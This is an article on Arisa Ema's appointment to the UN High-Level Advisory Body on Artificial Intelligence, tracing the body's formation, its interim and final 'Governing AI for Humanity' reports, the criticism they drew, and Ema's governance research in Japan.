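# Arisa Ema and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence

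## The UN Advisory Body and Ema's appointment in October 2023

Arisa Ema is an associate professor at the University of Tokyo who works in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed her to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 people from 33 countries. Their job was to recommend how states might govern AI through international rules, standards and institutions. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Both are collective texts, and there is little public record of what any single member contributed.

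### From the 2020 Roadmap to the launch

Guterres had set out his plan for such a body three years earlier, in the United Nations Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of May 2020, his response to the proposals of an earlier expert panel. The Roadmap said that developing countries were largely absent from the forums that discussed AI, and that those forums were not connected to one another. More than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles already existed, but no common platform brought them together. Governments also lacked the expertise to use or oversee AI. Guterres therefore intended to set up a "multi-stakeholder" body, in which companies, academics and civil society groups would sit alongside governments.

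The body planned in 2020 would have brought together member states, UN entities, interested companies, universities and civil society groups. The one that Guterres launched in 2023 consisted of individuals, whereas under the earlier plan someone like Ema would have represented her university, if she had taken part at all.

Guterres returned to the plan once generative AI, which produces text, images or speech on request, had reached the general public. On 12 June 2023 he announced that he intended to create the body, at a press briefing covered in New India Abroad's *UN Secretary-General calls for AI watchdog*. He said there that the loudest alarm over generative AI came from the developers who had designed it. Five weeks later the Security Council held its first debate on AI, and Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said he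 was "shocked and impressed" by the new systems. He argued for a new UN entity that would gather expertise, help countries to use AI and limit its risks, and run any monitoring they agreed on. He described the advisory board as "a first step" that would report back on the options.

Guterres launched the body in New York on 26 October 2023. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described using an AI app to watch himself deliver a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak. He argued for acting through the UN mostly because a handful of companies and countries held the expertise, which could widen existing inequalities. He also listed disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud among the harms of AI. He asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding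 of risks, and ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development aims for 2030. These were to inform negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital matters that member states planned to adopt in September 2024. The members held their first meeting online the next day, 27 October.

### A mandate to advise

The body's terms of reference, printed as an annex to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for a first report by 31 December 2023 with a high-level analysis of options. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI, so the members were free not to propose one. The term was one year, which the Secretary-General could extend. The members had to avoid duplicating existing forums. They also had to respect "national,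 regional, and industry prerogatives", which ruled out many options from the start.

These terms did not oblige governments or companies to act on the advice or respond to it. In *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, an article for TIME, Henshall (2023) judged that the body would have little power itself but might shape a future UN agency. When a reporter pressed Guterres on the UN's role at Davos in January 2024, he replied that the UN has "no power and no money" (United Nations, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*). He called this an enormous advantage because it left the UN with no interests to protect, though that claim is open to doubt. He was clear that the group would propose and the member states would decide.

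Money was short. The terms of reference left donors to fund the secretariat, outside the regular UN budget. A United Nations project document from November, *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), requested $357,581 for twelve months, including about $255,000 for travel. It also allotted up to $63,317 to support work on the interim report, including consultants to do research and help with drafting. Their involvement makes it harder to identify a particular member's contribution to the text. In the document's table of risks, officials rated a failure to reach timely consensus within the body as "possible" and its impact as "major".

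### How the UN chose the members

The UN invited nominations until 31 August 2023. Its public call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for experts in AI governance or in fields that apply AI, from government, industry, civil society or universities. People could nominate themselves, and member states could also nominate candidates.

The terms of reference gave the selection to the Secretary-General, but in practice his staff sifted the nominees. Henshall reported that, according to a senior UN official, the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology had picked the group with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO. According to the United Nations project document, the UN human rights office jointly ran the selection and UN Women was invited to help. These accounts are compatible, but none explains why some nominees were chosen over others.

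Published figures for the number of candidates differ. The University of Tokyo's *Associate Professor EMA Arisa elected to the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body* gives more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. A set of UN slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives the same number of nominees. A later UN web page, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, gives over 2,000 nominations. The figures may both be right, since several nominations can name the same person, but the UN page does not explain the difference. On either figure, roughly one candidate in fifty got a seat.

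Sources differ on the size of the body. An early United Nations notice, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, gives a figure of up to 32 experts. Most announcements from October 2023 give 38, including Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023), while the University of Tokyo's notice gives both 38 and 39. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), announcing the appointment of one of its own professors, listed 38 experts plus one member from the UN Secretariat. That member was Amandeep Singh Gill, the Envoy on Technology, whose office also hosted the secretariat. The increase from 32 to 38 was therefore a change of plan, whereas the figure of 39 simply adds Gill to the 38 experts.

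Twenty of the 39 members were women. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI at the time of the launch, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Other members included the chief technology officer of OpenAI, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for auditing AI training datasets. Several members worked for companies that any international rules would affect. When reporters asked about conflicts of interest, the UN official answered that "impartiality will come about organically" from putting the various interests together, according to Henshall. This assumed that the interests would offset one another, which was fairly optimistic given how much more the companies knew about their own systems than the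 other members did.

All members served in a personal capacity. According to the opening page of the United Nations final report, the text represents a majority consensus. Members affirm their broad agreement with it but are not expected to endorse every point, and their membership does not imply their employers' endorsement. Ema's listing as a member is therefore good evidence that she broadly agreed with the report, but not that she wrote or liked any particular recommendation. Her membership also does not commit the University of Tokyo or the Japanese government to the report.

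### Ema's career before the appointment

Researchers in STS study who builds technologies and for whom, and what happens when an office or a hospital starts to use them. They do not usually build the technologies themselves. According to her online CV, Ema took all three of her degrees in the field at the University of Tokyo and was a visiting student at Sussex and Cornell. Her 2012 doctoral thesis was about the conflict between security and privacy, and about public attitudes to surveillance technologies. She still lists surveillance studies as one of her two fields. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* describes her main interest as the benefits and risks of AI, which she investigates by organising interdisciplinary research groups.

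After three years at Kyoto University, Ema returned to Tokyo in 2015, first to a programme that trains science interpreters and then to a policy research institute. She joined the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives in 2019 and was an associate professor there from April 2021 until October 2023. In November 2023 she moved to Tokyo College, also part of the university. The UN launched the advisory body in her last week at the Institute, though the university's notice already lists her at Tokyo College. Since 2017 she has also been a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, a large Japanese research organisation.

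Ema has served on many committees alongside her research. She dates her first government panel on AI to 2016, at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and she joined a second at the Cabinet Office the same year. In 2018 she joined the Cabinet Office council that released the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in 2019. By 2023 she was on study groups about intellectual property, the metaverse, and guidelines for businesses that operate AI. Outside the Japanese government, she co-chaired the Japan committee of an AI ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE and served on a World Health Organization expert committee on AI and health. From 2020 she belonged to the working group on the future of work at the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of mostly like-minded governments. From 2022 she was on the policy steering committee of the Partnership on AI, which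 brings companies and civil society groups together.

Ema's seven years on such panels probably made her an attractive candidate for a body that had to write a report in two months. The UN's published biography lists several of these panels but gives no reason for her selection, and neither the University of Tokyo nor RIKEN AIP (2023) said in its announcement who nominated her.

Ema's CV calls her "an elected member" of the Advisory Body, but there was no vote. The Secretary-General appointed the members from the pool of nominees. The headline of the University of Tokyo notice also uses "elected", although its first sentence uses "appointed", and OIST used "elected" for its own professor. RIKEN's term, "selected", is accurate. Loose translation is the most likely explanation for "elected", since all the notices that use it come from Japanese institutions or their staff.

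### The other member from Japan

The United Nations' official list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), places Ema under Japan with Hiroaki Kitano, a professor at OIST and chief technology officer of Sony Group. Few countries had more than one member. The United States had three, and China and India had two each. The Netherlands also had two if one counts Virginia Dignum, who is listed as Portuguese and Dutch.

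Unlike Ema, Kitano works for a company whose products AI rules would affect. He supervises research and development across Sony's electronics, semiconductor and entertainment businesses. In his statement on the appointment, published by OIST, he spoke of a new industrial revolution and of his own project to develop "AI scientists" that make discoveries with a high degree of autonomy. He saw governance as part of developing a powerful technology properly, while Ema's training had taught her to ask about the people a technology affects.

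The contrast between Kitano and Ema has limits. Kitano is also a respected scientist, who won a major AI research award in 1993 and helped found the field of systems biology, and Ema has advised a company, ABEJA, on AI ethics since 2019. According to the United Nations transcript, Kitano also insisted at Davos that members gave their views as independent individuals and did not repeat those of their organisations.

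Kitano's role on the Advisory Body is also somewhat better documented. He co-chaired one of its working groups and spoke to the press at Davos beside Guterres. Ema was not among the members who spoke there. An annex to the United Nations' interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists five working groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability (making different countries' rules work together), norms and values, and international institutions, but does not show who sat in each.

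### Japan in 2023

Ema and Kitano were already advising the Japanese government on AI policy. Both had been members of its AI Strategy Council, a group of outside experts, since the council was set up in May 2023.

That year Japan also held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, and used it to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. No court or regulator enforces the code, which was still in preparation when Guterres launched the Advisory Body. UN officials saw the two efforts as connected, and the United Nations project document lists the G7's Hiroshima initiative among the initiatives that the Advisory Body should contact.

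The G7 and UN efforts were connected, but the G7 worked among seven governments that already agreed on much, while Guterres wanted a forum that included other countries as well. He warned at Davos that AI governance must not become an exercise for "the club of rich countries". The UN later counted participation in seven international AI initiatives, including the Hiroshima AI Process. According to the UN slides, Japan, a G7 member, was one of only seven countries that belonged to all of them, while 118 belonged to none.

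At the same press encounter, a reporter suggested that the separate G7, British and UN efforts amounted to the fragmentation that the UN said it wanted to avoid. Kitano disagreed. He took part in several of these forums, including the Hiroshima process, and the discussions seemed to him to be converging. Ema lists no seat in the Hiroshima process on her CV. Her documented ties to Japanese policy in those months were through the AI Strategy Council and the ministries' study groups.

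## From the interim report to Governing AI for Humanity

The Advisory Body published its interim report, about thirty pages long, on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after its members first met. The law professor David Kaye (2024) noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that the members had obviously written it quickly. They described what international AI governance should achieve but put off deciding who should do the work. They addressed that in the final report of September 2024 with seven recommendations, most of them modest. Both reports carry the same disclaimer that they reflect a majority consensus of the members.

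### The interim report

The members expected AI to help with everyday tasks, science and public services, and in sectors such as farming and health. Their interim report cited flood-warning systems that already covered more than 80 countries. But most of the world lacked the data, skilled people and computing power to build or adapt such systems, and about 2.6 billion people had no internet access. The members also worried about "missed uses", where too much caution keeps a useful tool from people who need it, such as pupils without decent schools.

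The advisory body's members thought a complete list of AI risks was "a fool's errand" and sorted risks by who or what could be harmed: individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values. Someone drafting rules this way would start with a vulnerable group, such as children, and work out how AI could harm them. The members also mentioned that uncontrollable AI might threaten humanity's existence, but noted that experts disagree about how to assess this risk. They were firmer about weapons, writing that machines should never select and harm people autonomously.

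The advisory body used "global governance deficit" to mean that AI reached further than the rules governing it. A few companies in even fewer states developed the technology and took most of the rewards. National laws applied only within each country's borders, and in many countries developers were in effect policing themselves. Governments and companies had written many similarly worded principles but had not agreed on how to apply them, and much of the global South had taken no part in the discussion.

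The members offered five guiding principles for any new institution:

1. AI should be governed inclusively, for the benefit of all.
2. It must be governed in the public interest.
3. Its governance should develop in step with that of data, and should promote "data commons", shared pools of data for public use.
4. Governance must be universal and networked, with companies, academics and civil society working alongside states.
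5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals.

Few governments would object to any of these headings, but the members were bolder in the text under the second. They wrote that self-regulation would not be enough and that states would have to enforce binding norms.

The interim report followed its principles with seven functions, arranged by "institutional hardness", from scientific assessment at the soft end to compliance at the hard end. The members estimated that states could set up regular assessments within 6 to 12 months, but would need more than three years for enforcement or verification. They called their approach "form follows function" and proposed no single model. They partly departed from this approach under the fourth principle, where they called for "a new organizational structure" to coordinate and supervise.

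The second function, interoperability, illustrates the approach. Countries define AI and measure its risks differently. Interoperable rules would still differ but would work together. The members later compared this to aviation, where shared standards allow a plane from New York to land in Geneva without a new safety audit. The equivalent for AI might be a regulator in Tokyo accepting a discrimination test that a company had already run to satisfy European rules.

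The interim report divided this function into four jobs: including every country and interested group, holding regular meetings to compare policies and agree on vocabulary, coordinating existing international bodies, and aligning the rules. The members allowed up to a year to set up the first three and up to two years for the last. They also wanted a Global AI Governance Framework, endorsed at the UN, which might need an international agreement. They suggested drawing on two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but did not decide whether existing bodies or a new one should be in charge.

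### Consultations and the last meeting in Singapore

The members then invited comments and, according to the UN's final report, received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. They also held 18 "deep dive" sessions on single topics, such as education or children, with more than 500 experts, and over 40 other meetings with governments, UN entities and interested groups.

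Other counts differ slightly. An annex to the same report lists 19 deep-dive sessions, and a United Nations web page gives more than 50 consultation sessions and over 2,000 participants overall. Another annex lists 47 engagements in 2024, including events in Seoul, Macau and Singapore. None of its entries names an event in Japan.

The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, commented on the interim report section by section, from the opportunities to the institutional functions (APC 2024). Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, took part in the session on data on 13 May. In their written input, *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report*, Gurumurthy and Ashraf asked for controls to stop free-riding on public data and for recognition of the sovereignty of the communities that the data come from.

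The UN also surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries in May 2024. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. Respondents were most often this concerned about damage to information integrity (78 per cent) and military use by states (75 per cent), while fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in unintended ways. The organisers drew the invitation list from their own networks and half of the respondents were nationals of Western countries, so the results are a rough guide to expert opinion at best. A second survey, on opportunities, ran from 9 to 21 August, when the members had probably already settled their main recommendations.

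The members had held their third and last in-person meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Carme Artigas, one of the co-chairs, reported from there by video link to an ITU conference that week. The ITU's *AI Governance Day* records the six conclusions she listed: give policymakers reliable scientific information, link existing governance efforts through regular dialogue, cooperate on standards, help the global South avoid an AI divide, pool money and other resources, and set up a coordinating mechanism. All six reappear as recommendations in the final report. Only the report's data framework had no item of its own on her list. The members had therefore agreed on most of the structure almost four months before they published it.

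### Which countries take part

The final report supports its case for UN involvement with a count of participation in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

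Besides Japan, only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 belonged to none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. All 29 countries in the Western group belonged to at least one.

The figure of seven partly reflects the sample. Those seven countries are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so other countries could hardly have joined them all. The figure of 118 is more informative, because non-members can support the OECD and G7 texts, but few poorer countries had done so. The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which have a much wider reach. Japan's full participation sets it apart from most of its neighbours in the UN's Asia-Pacific group.

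### The seven recommendations

The first recommendation is an international scientific panel on AI. It would have 30 to 50 members from different disciplines, serving unpaid and as individuals for an initial three to five years. They would publish a yearly report on capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. They would mostly review existing research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The UN has since created such a panel, and UN News (2026) covered its warnings in July.

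The second proposal was a policy dialogue, held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, where governments would discuss the panel's findings. Each session would have one part on national approaches and another for contributions from companies and civil society. Governments could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents.

The third proposal, an AI standards exchange, responds to rapid growth in technical standards. According to the report, the main international standards bodies had 3 AI standards in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, yet they had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. The UN would not write standards of its own.

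Two proposals would help countries that lack resources. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world, ideally with one or two in each region. The centres would train officials and give local researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power, data and "sandboxes", controlled settings for trying out a system. A global fund for AI would help to support this work with money and donated resources. Its purpose was "to put a floor under the AI divide", and the members stressed that it could not guarantee access to the most advanced computing.

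They estimated that the work needed $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. Raising that much might be hard, since by their own figures private donors had given the UN's existing joint fund for the development goals only $83,155 since 2017.

The sixth proposal is a global framework for AI training data. A UN agency, perhaps the UN commission on trade law, would start a process to agree on definitions, principles and standards for recording where data come from. The framework would include model contracts and data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on terms the owners set. Trusts would partly provide what Gurumurthy and Ashraf wanted for communities, but the members ruled out any new data rights.

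A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support all of this. It would report to the Secretary-General, borrow some of its staff from other UN agencies, and help the UN to "speak with one voice" on AI. It would have no powers over companies or states.

### Why the members did not propose an agency

The terms of reference allowed the members of the body to design a new international agency, but they decided not to recommend one for the time being. Their consultations had persuaded them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members of the body also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported that the experts had held back from suggesting a "muscular"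 world body.

The members considered what such an agency might look like. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy in return for guarantees that they will not use it to make weapons. The members thought this comparison was limited. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, hard to hide, and dependent on specific materials that states largely control. But companies hold much of the most capable AI, and its military uses may be cheap and easy to conceal. The members were somewhat encouraged by finance, where international bodies have spread common standards against money laundering without a treaty.

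They also named developments that might justify an agency later: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The agency might then monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. The members conceded that waiting for a threat to appear could make any response too late. They therefore wanted the scientific panel to watch for threats and governments to share information in the policy dialogue. But they set no measurable thresholds and left any decision to start formal negotiations to the member states, so this safeguard depends on governments acting early on a warning.

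### What changed between the reports

Comparing the seven functions of the interim report with the final proposals shows where the members became more cautious.

| Function in the interim report | Nearest equivalent in the final report |
|---|---|
| Assess where AI is heading | Scientific panel |
| Make national rules interoperable | Policy dialogue, without the general framework |
| Harmonise standards and risk management | Standards exchange |
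| Help people to build and use AI across borders | Parts of the fund and data framework |
| Share talent, computing power and data | Capacity network, fund and data framework |
| Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Voluntary incident reports; the rest left for a possible agency |
| Ensure compliance and accountability | Left for a possible agency |

In the interim report, the members wrote that the world "must" create the capacity to monitor and respond to AI threats. In the final report, they accepted the argument that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations. Some of the people they consulted disagreed and had asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth". The members also dropped the idea of rating existing and upcoming AI models on a risk scale, and the scientific panel's tasks do not include it.

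Governing AI for Humanity strengthened other parts of the interim report. The fifth principle, on international law and human rights, had drawn the most support in the consultations, and the members put human rights at the centre of all seven recommendations. They also gave data governance, which the interim report had treated briefly, its own proposal. They urged states to follow up on the call to complete treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons by 2026.

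### Criticism and the replies

Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, welcomed much of the interim report, including its attention to countries outside the centres of AI development. His main complaint was that its proposals did not address the problems it identified. He asked why interoperability was the answer if the problem was that a few companies and states held too much power. Common rules are convenient for multinational companies, but a country might have good reasons to regulate in its own way. Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) wrote in comments to the UN, which she later published as a blog post, that interoperability was "easier said than done" and asked what it would mean in practice.

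In the final report, the members argued that without common ground, countries might weaken their rules to attract business. Small firms in developing countries had also told them that inconsistent standards raised their costs. But the members wrote that governing every aspect of AI globally was neither possible nor desirable. This answers part of Kaye's question, but under the policy dialogue, governments would still have to work out what to do when two national laws conflict.

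Kaye was also puzzled that the members had not considered antitrust law, the obvious legal tool against concentrated economic power. In a brief reply, they left competition policy to national and regional authorities and suggested it as a possible workshop topic. They relied instead on widening access to data and computing power, which may help smaller developers but does not reduce the power of the largest ones.

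Kaye was also surprised that the interim report never mentioned the UN human rights office. The final report includes it as a source of staff for the AI office and a participant in work on standards, but this is well short of the central role he wanted. He had also found little about the environment in the interim report. The members later noted that few agreed standards existed for AI's energy use, but they made no separate recommendation.

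Nordås disputed the interim report's claim that the benefits of AI were going largely to a handful of states, companies and individuals. She pointed to early studies in which less experienced workers gained most from using AI. The final report says more cautiously that widening digital divides "could" limit the benefits to a few. The members did not say whether her comment had prompted the change.

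Participation was also disputed. Kaye had asked for civil society groups and technical experts to have accredited seats in governance forums, and even to chair some of them. Connected by Data, a British group that wants communities to have a say in how organisations use data, focused on the first guiding principle. In *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Davies argued on the group's behalf that inclusive governance needs institutions able to carry it out.

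The final report acknowledges feedback of this kind and offers civil society places in the standards exchange and on the board of the fund. In the policy dialogue, however, such groups would contribute expertise while governments remained in charge, and members of the public would have no defined role. As the UN prepared its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026, Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, again asked the organisers to draw on the public's wish to take part.

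Another criticism of the final report was that it hyped AI. In *The United Nations has a plan to govern AI*, republished by Asia Times, Assaad (2024) objected to the statement that no one understands all of AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, replied that engineers understand many AI systems well. In her view, talk of AI evolving by itself shifts responsibility away from the companies that build it. She also criticised the use of "hallucinations" for false outputs as a marketing term. She wrote that members from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI might bring views biased towards commercial interests. They should also have brought a better understanding of the technology, she argued, so the disputed statement made her doubt the advantages of including them.

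Her criticism is only partly fair. The disputed sentence is too broad for AI as a whole, but it is accurate for large language models, which were the main reason for the Advisory Body's work. In the next sentence, the members object that decision-makers are not held accountable for systems they do not understand, so they were hardly excusing the industry. They also preferred the word "confabulations" and put "hallucinations" in quotation marks. Elsewhere they warned that the difficulty of telling hype from reality gives large AI companies an advantage, and called for independent experts to check claims about benefits.

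Assaad's argument would have been stronger against the report's economic claims, which she did not discuss. The report cites a *Foreign Affairs* article on the productivity gains that AI might bring, co-written by James Manyika, the Google executive who co-chaired the Advisory Body.

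## What Ema brought to the work

Manyika's article ties one passage of the final report to a named member, but the evidence for Ema is only indirect. It comes mostly from Japan and consists of an interview, a working paper, slides, event reports and the minutes of a government meeting. These sources show fairly clearly what she thought about AI governance before she joined the Advisory Body, but they contain much less about what she did there.

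### Inclusion in Japanese AI ethics

APF Canada, a foundation concerned with Asia, interviewed Ema before she visited in February 2020. She said that a controversy about gender, caused by the cover of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal in 2014, had helped to start the Japanese debate on AI ethics. The society then set up an ethics committee, which Ema joined. She and her colleagues also founded an interdisciplinary group on AI and society.

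Ema told the foundation that interest in AI focused more on economic innovation in Japan than in Western countries, and that the focus on inclusion was still weak. She pointed out that women made up 13.8 per cent of the group that wrote Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, in which she had served, and 43.1 per cent of the European group that wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Yet the Japanese principles made inclusion part of their "basic philosophy". Ema regarded such biases as a problem of Japanese society more than of AI. Two committees are thin evidence about a whole country, but she also noted that Japan ranked last in the G7 in the Global Gender Gap Report 2020.

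She also recalled a scandal from November 2019, when a project associate professor at her university tweeted racist opinions about whom the AI company he ran would hire. He then claimed that machine learning had produced his comments. Three Japanese research communities responded with a statement that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions. In her later work, she returned to the question of who is responsible for a decision when a machine has played a part in it.

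### The working paper of March 2023

*AI ガバナンスの課題と展望* (Ema, 2023), a working paper on the problems and prospects of AI governance, gives a fuller account of her views. Ema published it seven months before her appointment, so it is the best guide to the ideas she took to the UN. It discusses three problems: how to turn principles into practice, how people and machines should work together, and how to reconcile the habits of the software industry with those of fields such as medicine, where errors can kill.

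Ema noted that the debate on AI principles was much less advanced in Africa and Central Asia than in the West, and that some people in the global South questioned why Western norms alone should shape it. She cited an African speaker at a webinar her institute had held that month. The speaker had pointed out that Western norms stress individual autonomy, whereas in some African cultures the community, perhaps through its chief, decides about marriage, business or medical treatment. A rule that relies on a patient's own consent would suit Western settings better than those cultures.

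Ema saw two ways of dealing with such differences. Countries could share rules as far as their values allowed, or they could keep different rules and make them interoperable. She argued for interoperability largely on practical grounds, citing supply chains. Many Japanese companies sell to other companies, so an AI service may pass through a model developer, a service provider and a vendor before anyone uses it. If every customer demanded a different method of governance, the vendor would have to do similar work several times and might decide AI was not worth the trouble.

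She also thought that badly designed governance could backfire. Start-ups cannot easily pay for the internal auditors and complaints desks that large companies have. If products that used AI took longer to approve, a company might hide the AI in its product and present it as a slightly improved version of an old one. Governments might also refuse to buy from companies that had no AI principles. Ema found this ironic, since the principles were supposed to promote an inclusive society.

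On the second problem, she thought the right division of work depends on the field. Japan's health ministry had made clear in 2018 that AI only supports medical care and that the doctor makes the final judgement. In go and shogi, where programs already outperform people, players study the programs' moves and devise new ones of their own. Ema recommended that each field draw up its own classification, much as car engineers have defined levels of driving automation, and that countries use these classifications as a common basis for discussion. Users would then know which tasks the machine performs and which are left to them. She mentioned AI weapons as a case where states were still debating how far people must be involved.

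The third problem is the most distinctive part of the paper. Software companies tend to treat a product as a "permanent beta", a test version they keep correcting after people start using it. Medicine and transport have a "safety culture", which requires long trials before release. Continuous learning keeps an AI system up to date, but it also makes the system's performance hard to guarantee, and its predictions may get worse if nobody has time to check the new data. Ema did not want either culture to replace the other, but she thought law was too slow for such a technology and that laws that kept changing would be unrealistic to comply with. She therefore saw non-binding frameworks and tools as one solution.

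At the end of the paper, Ema described how a group at her institute drafted proposals for the 2023 G7 summit. The group interviewed nearly 40 experts from Japan and abroad, then held a two-day workshop with nearly 30 people. After the participants had agreed on the outline, the words "as far as possible" were added in two places, though Ema did not record who had asked for them. She explained that the words mattered because no country or organisation could impose its standards on others, but AI services crossed borders and still needed compatible rules.

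### The council meeting of 7 November 2023

Eleven days after the Advisory Body first met, Japan's AI Strategy Council held a 40-minute meeting in Tokyo. The Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the official summary, lists those present but does not say which member made which remark.

One member pointed out that the Hiroshima AI Process and the British safety summit dealt with advanced, high-risk AI, whereas Japan's planned guidelines for businesses and the UN talks in which the member was taking part covered a broader range. The member wanted the council to be clear about which systems it meant and whether it was approaching them through risks, rights or the context of use. The member also thought Japan should lead the international debate through the Hiroshima process while keeping its domestic and international positions consistent. Otherwise, the maker of a simple hiring tool,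 for example, might struggle to tell which of Japan's rules applied to it.

The speaker was very probably Ema. Of the seven council members who attended, only she sat on the Advisory Body. Kitano, the other member of both groups, is not on the attendance list. The Cabinet Office summary gives seven remarks for that part of the discussion, and the subjects of some of the others suggest different speakers. One speaker talked about approaches from Chinese companies that make manga with AI, which fits the head of Cork, a company that represents manga artists. The emphasis on context also resembles Ema's working paper.

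This is an inference, because the speaker could have been another member referring to a different UN forum, such as the Internet Governance Forum, which had met in Kyoto the month before. But the speaker described continuing involvement in UN discussions, which fits the Advisory Body better than a conference that had ended. If Ema was the speaker, she was using what she had learned at the UN to question Japanese policy within two weeks of starting on the Advisory Body. There is no equally good evidence of influence from Japan on the UN.

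### Ema's work during the UN term

In January 2024 the Japanese academic journal Trends in the Sciences ran a special feature on AI and ethics. It included *インタビュー 東京大学国際高等研究所東京カレッジ准教授 江間有沙氏* (Ema and Inose, 2024), a 19-page interview Ema did with the historian Kumie Inose. The issue appeared within weeks of the interim report and eight months before the final one, so the interview cannot include Ema's assessment of the seven recommendations.

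Two events at the University of Tokyo suggest what interested her and her colleagues in those months. In March 2024 her current and former institutes brought companies and officials together with specialists from the Global Partnership on AI. According to the organisers' account, the Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI ガバナンスの実践と課題の共有のためのネットワーキングイベント* (2024), Europe and the United States were ahead in the debate on AI ethics, but their concerns did not always match the problems Japanese organisations saw. The organisers argued that AI services are rooted in society, so nobody can ignore culture and institutions. They did not attribute this view to Ema, though it is close to what she had written a year earlier.

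The second event, on 24 August 2024, was a workshop for members of the public. Ema opened it for the Japanese research team, less than four weeks before the UN published the final report. About 60 participants discussed generative AI, facial recognition and AI for dealing with child abuse, according to Tokyo College's report on the workshop, *グローバル AI ダイアローグ* (2024). A team at the Technical University of Munich led the series, which included similar workshops in Germany and Nigeria so that researchers could compare the results. The policy dialogue that Ema and her fellow members proposed to the UN gave ordinary citizens no such role, although they called for "broad-based public engagement" in the conclusion of the final report.

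Several other members wrote about the final report in the press. The United Nations slides on the report's reception list four opinion articles, including one by Anna Christmann, the only German member, about her experience on the body. None of the four is by Ema. The list is not exhaustive, so she may have commented elsewhere, but no published assessment by her of the finished report has been found.

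### From principles to transparency reports

Ema gave a keynote talk for a Japanese education ministry programme in January 2025. Her slides, *人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会* (Ema, 2025), return to the subject of discrimination. She explained that machine learning is based on statistics, so it assumes that the future will be like the past and reproduces existing prejudices. She cited facial recognition that was less accurate for women with darker skin, and a recruitment system that marked applicants down for words associated with women. The slide that introduces her lists six Japanese committees and advisory posts but not the UN body. This was perhaps natural for an audience of Japanese teachers, but it also suggests that she made little of the UN appointment in her work in Japan.

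Her main project in 2025 was much closer to the first problem in her working paper. Under a reporting framework that began operating fully that year, organisations in the Hiroshima AI Process voluntarily publish reports on how they develop and manage AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, acts as the secretariat. Tokyo College's *What is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework?* (2025) announced a webinar on the framework in July. In November, Ema presented a draft handbook for organisations that want to write these reports.

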